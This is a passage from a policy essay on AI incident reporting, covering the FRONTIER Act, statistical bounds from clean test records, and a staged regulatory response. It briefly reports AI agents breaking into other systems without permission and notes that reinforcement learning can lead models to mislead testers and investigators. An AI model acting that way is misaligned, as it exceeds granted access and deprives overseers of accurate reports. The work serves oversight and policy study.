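Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. They escalated the Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots only after grouping many small events. This took some judgment, because neither case reached the required severity in any single category of harm. They discarded OpenAI's failure to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker because AI had not caused the attack, but a national regulator would still have good reason to investigate.

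For continuous harms, they propose setting a normal level and acting when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A 10% rise in OpenAI's figure for signs of psychosis or mania, for example, would mean 56,000 more people. This method would catch a bad update quickly. But a product that harmed people at a steady rate from its first day would never trigger a response, so a regulator would also need a fixed limit.

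Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law depends too heavily on training compute. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers of downloadable models often cannot see how people use them, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the companies that build and run products with those models. They would also judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

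California could take some of these steps without a new law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the state still has to decide how to sort and prioritise information about incidents. They also want it to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Better sorting cannot help with incidents that nobody reports, though, so the narrow definition remains the bigger problem.

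### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill would widen the definition nationwide. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
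|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety plan; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | The same test at $5 billion and $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to assess catastrophic risks continuously |

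The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would treat "loss of control" of a frontier model and unauthorised access to a model's weights as critical safety incidents, even if no one is injured. Requiring an injury has kept most break-ins out of state reporting. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The bill does not define loss of control, so a company could still argue that an agent that broke into another firm's systems was only pursuing its assigned task.

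The bill sets a much higher threshold for action. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the bill defines catastrophe in nearly the same way as SB 53. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. These time limits are sensible, but beyond receiving reports, the government would gain few powers to deal with dangers smaller than a catastrophe.

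Two other provisions could leave gaps. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as algorithms improve. The bill would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so California might lose the chance to fix its definition. States could still pass laws on how people use AI and on protecting children.

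CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would let the Commerce Secretary set the thresholds by regulation.

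### How much a clean record can prove

A developer that wants to escape a restriction will usually point to tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That figure comes from an approximation that is poor for very small samples. For ten trials without a failure, an exact calculation gives a plausible failure rate of up to 26%. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so a regulator learns much less from 3,000 rewordings of one question than from 3,000 different questions.

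Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems using an upper bound like this. A regulator would publish the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which it applies. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound did not exceed the limit. This would at least require the regulator to put a number on the "acceptable" risk that the EU AI Act leaves undefined.

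In their example of a car's automatic braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. If each trial represented an hour of driving, the 3/n rule would require 3 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl instead use Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula that works badly for rare events. To bound a rate at one in a billion with 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 billion billion samples, even if none of them fails.

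Their method also estimates rare failures by fitting a bell curve to the model's confidence scores. This reduces the testing needed, but the estimate is accurate only if the curve fits far beyond the observed data. In tests that added typing errors to language models' input, the scores often failed a check for a bell curve. Certification is more realistic for common failures. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure by the 3/n rule, or 1.5 million by Hoeffding's inequality.

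### A response in five steps

A series of steps, each with its own trigger and an end or review date, could fill the missing middle of the FRONTIER Act. In the illustrative table, the 72-hour deadline and the time limits on restrictions come from the bill, and the other numbers are only examples.

| Step | Trigger | Action | End or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | A failure that could have caused injury, financial loss or a violation of rights | The company running the system records it and keeps the data | Delete after two years unless a case is open |
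| Report | The failure could have caused serious harm and could happen elsewhere | The developer tells the regulator within 72 hours | The regulator closes the case or investigates within 30 days |
| Investigate | Three reports with a shared cause in 90 days, or one narrowly avoided death | Independent investigators get the logs and access to the system | Findings due within 90 days |
| Restrict provisionally | Investigators reproduce the failure, or find that serious harm is likely before they can finish | The developer limits or switches off the dangerous function | Expires after 45 days; each 90-day renewal needs a new finding |
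| Withdraw | The failure persists after attempts to fix it, and no lesser restriction would control it | The developer takes the product off the market | Review after a year, or sooner if there is new evidence |

Suppose an AI agent prepares repeat prescriptions for 2,000 clinics. At one clinic it changes a weekly dose of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, to a daily one, which can kill. A pharmacist notices before the patient takes the wrong dose. The clinic logs the error and tells the developer. The developer reports it because the same error could happen at the other clinics, and this single near miss is enough to start an investigation.

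Investigators feed old prescriptions to the agent and reproduce the error within a week. The regulator then orders that for 45 days a pharmacist must approve every prescription for a drug that patients take weekly. The agent still handles everything else, so most patients notice no change.

The developer releases a fix and presents 3,000 clean tests. The clinics issue 20,000 weekly-dose prescriptions a month, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 20 dangerous errors a month. If the regulator wants a rate below 1 in 100,000, or about one error every five months, the developer needs roughly 300,000 clean tests. It could run them by replaying 15 months of old records, which would cost little. If one test failed, the developer would need about 474,000 tests in total. If the fix passes, the restriction ends and the regulator does not have to consider withdrawal.

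This near miss would not meet SB 53's threshold, and the FRONTIER Act probably would not cover it either, even if the agent used a frontier model. A regulator of medicines or medical devices could carry out these steps better than an office set up to prevent catastrophes.

The expiry date keeps a provisional measure from lasting for decades, as it could under European food law. But a dangerous product could return if the investigators are slow. A regulator can reduce that risk by starting the renewal early, if it has enough staff.

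### Would near-miss reporting work?

Near-miss reports could overwhelm the regulator. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and one in a million produces a reportable near miss. That makes 36,500 reports a year, somewhat fewer than the aviation system's long-run average of about 42,000. At one in 10,000, the regulator would receive 10,000 reports a day and could not read them all. The steps above therefore keep most failures in company logs. For frequent failures, monthly totals and a sample would be more useful than individual reports.

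Too many trivial reports can also hide a serious signal. If patients filed another 1,000 reports about headaches from the new drug in the earlier table, liver injuries would fall to 1.5% of the drug's reports. The ratio would drop to 1.5, below the level that prompts a review, even though the same number of patients had liver injuries.

An engineer who expects a lawsuit will write less down, and a company's lawyers will encourage that. Aviation addresses this by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes, and GovAI's safe harbour would test a similar approach for AI. But fear of enforcement can also do some good. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% after states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general. A reasonable compromise would waive penalties for near misses that a company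 reports on time, but not for harm to other people or for hiding an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report confidentially, but the summary lists no protection for employees who do so.

A duty to report burdens small firms less than a duty to investigate. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", so the bill's heavier duties depend on revenue and spending. Those thresholds work for audits, but a small company can run an agent that makes dangerous mistakes. Such a company could file a short form and leave the technical investigation to the model's developer. The US Coast Guard already runs a single contact point that passes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies to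 the right agency, so callers don't have to work out who is responsible.

Companies will also look for ways around any definition. Kesari found that when states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. American carmakers told regulators that faults were unrelated to safety, and one later recalled cars for the same faults.

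An AI rule would be harder to evade if it described something observable, such as an agent entering a computer system without the owner's permission. Inspectors could check a random sample of logs against the reports. They should also not treat a low number of reports as proof of safety, because that would reward companies for not looking. Anthropic, for example, found its own break-ins only when it went back through its test records.

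Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for its results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is not yet a reliable way to minimise this. Investigators should therefore not rely on a model's account of an incident, and developers should keep logs where the model cannot change them.
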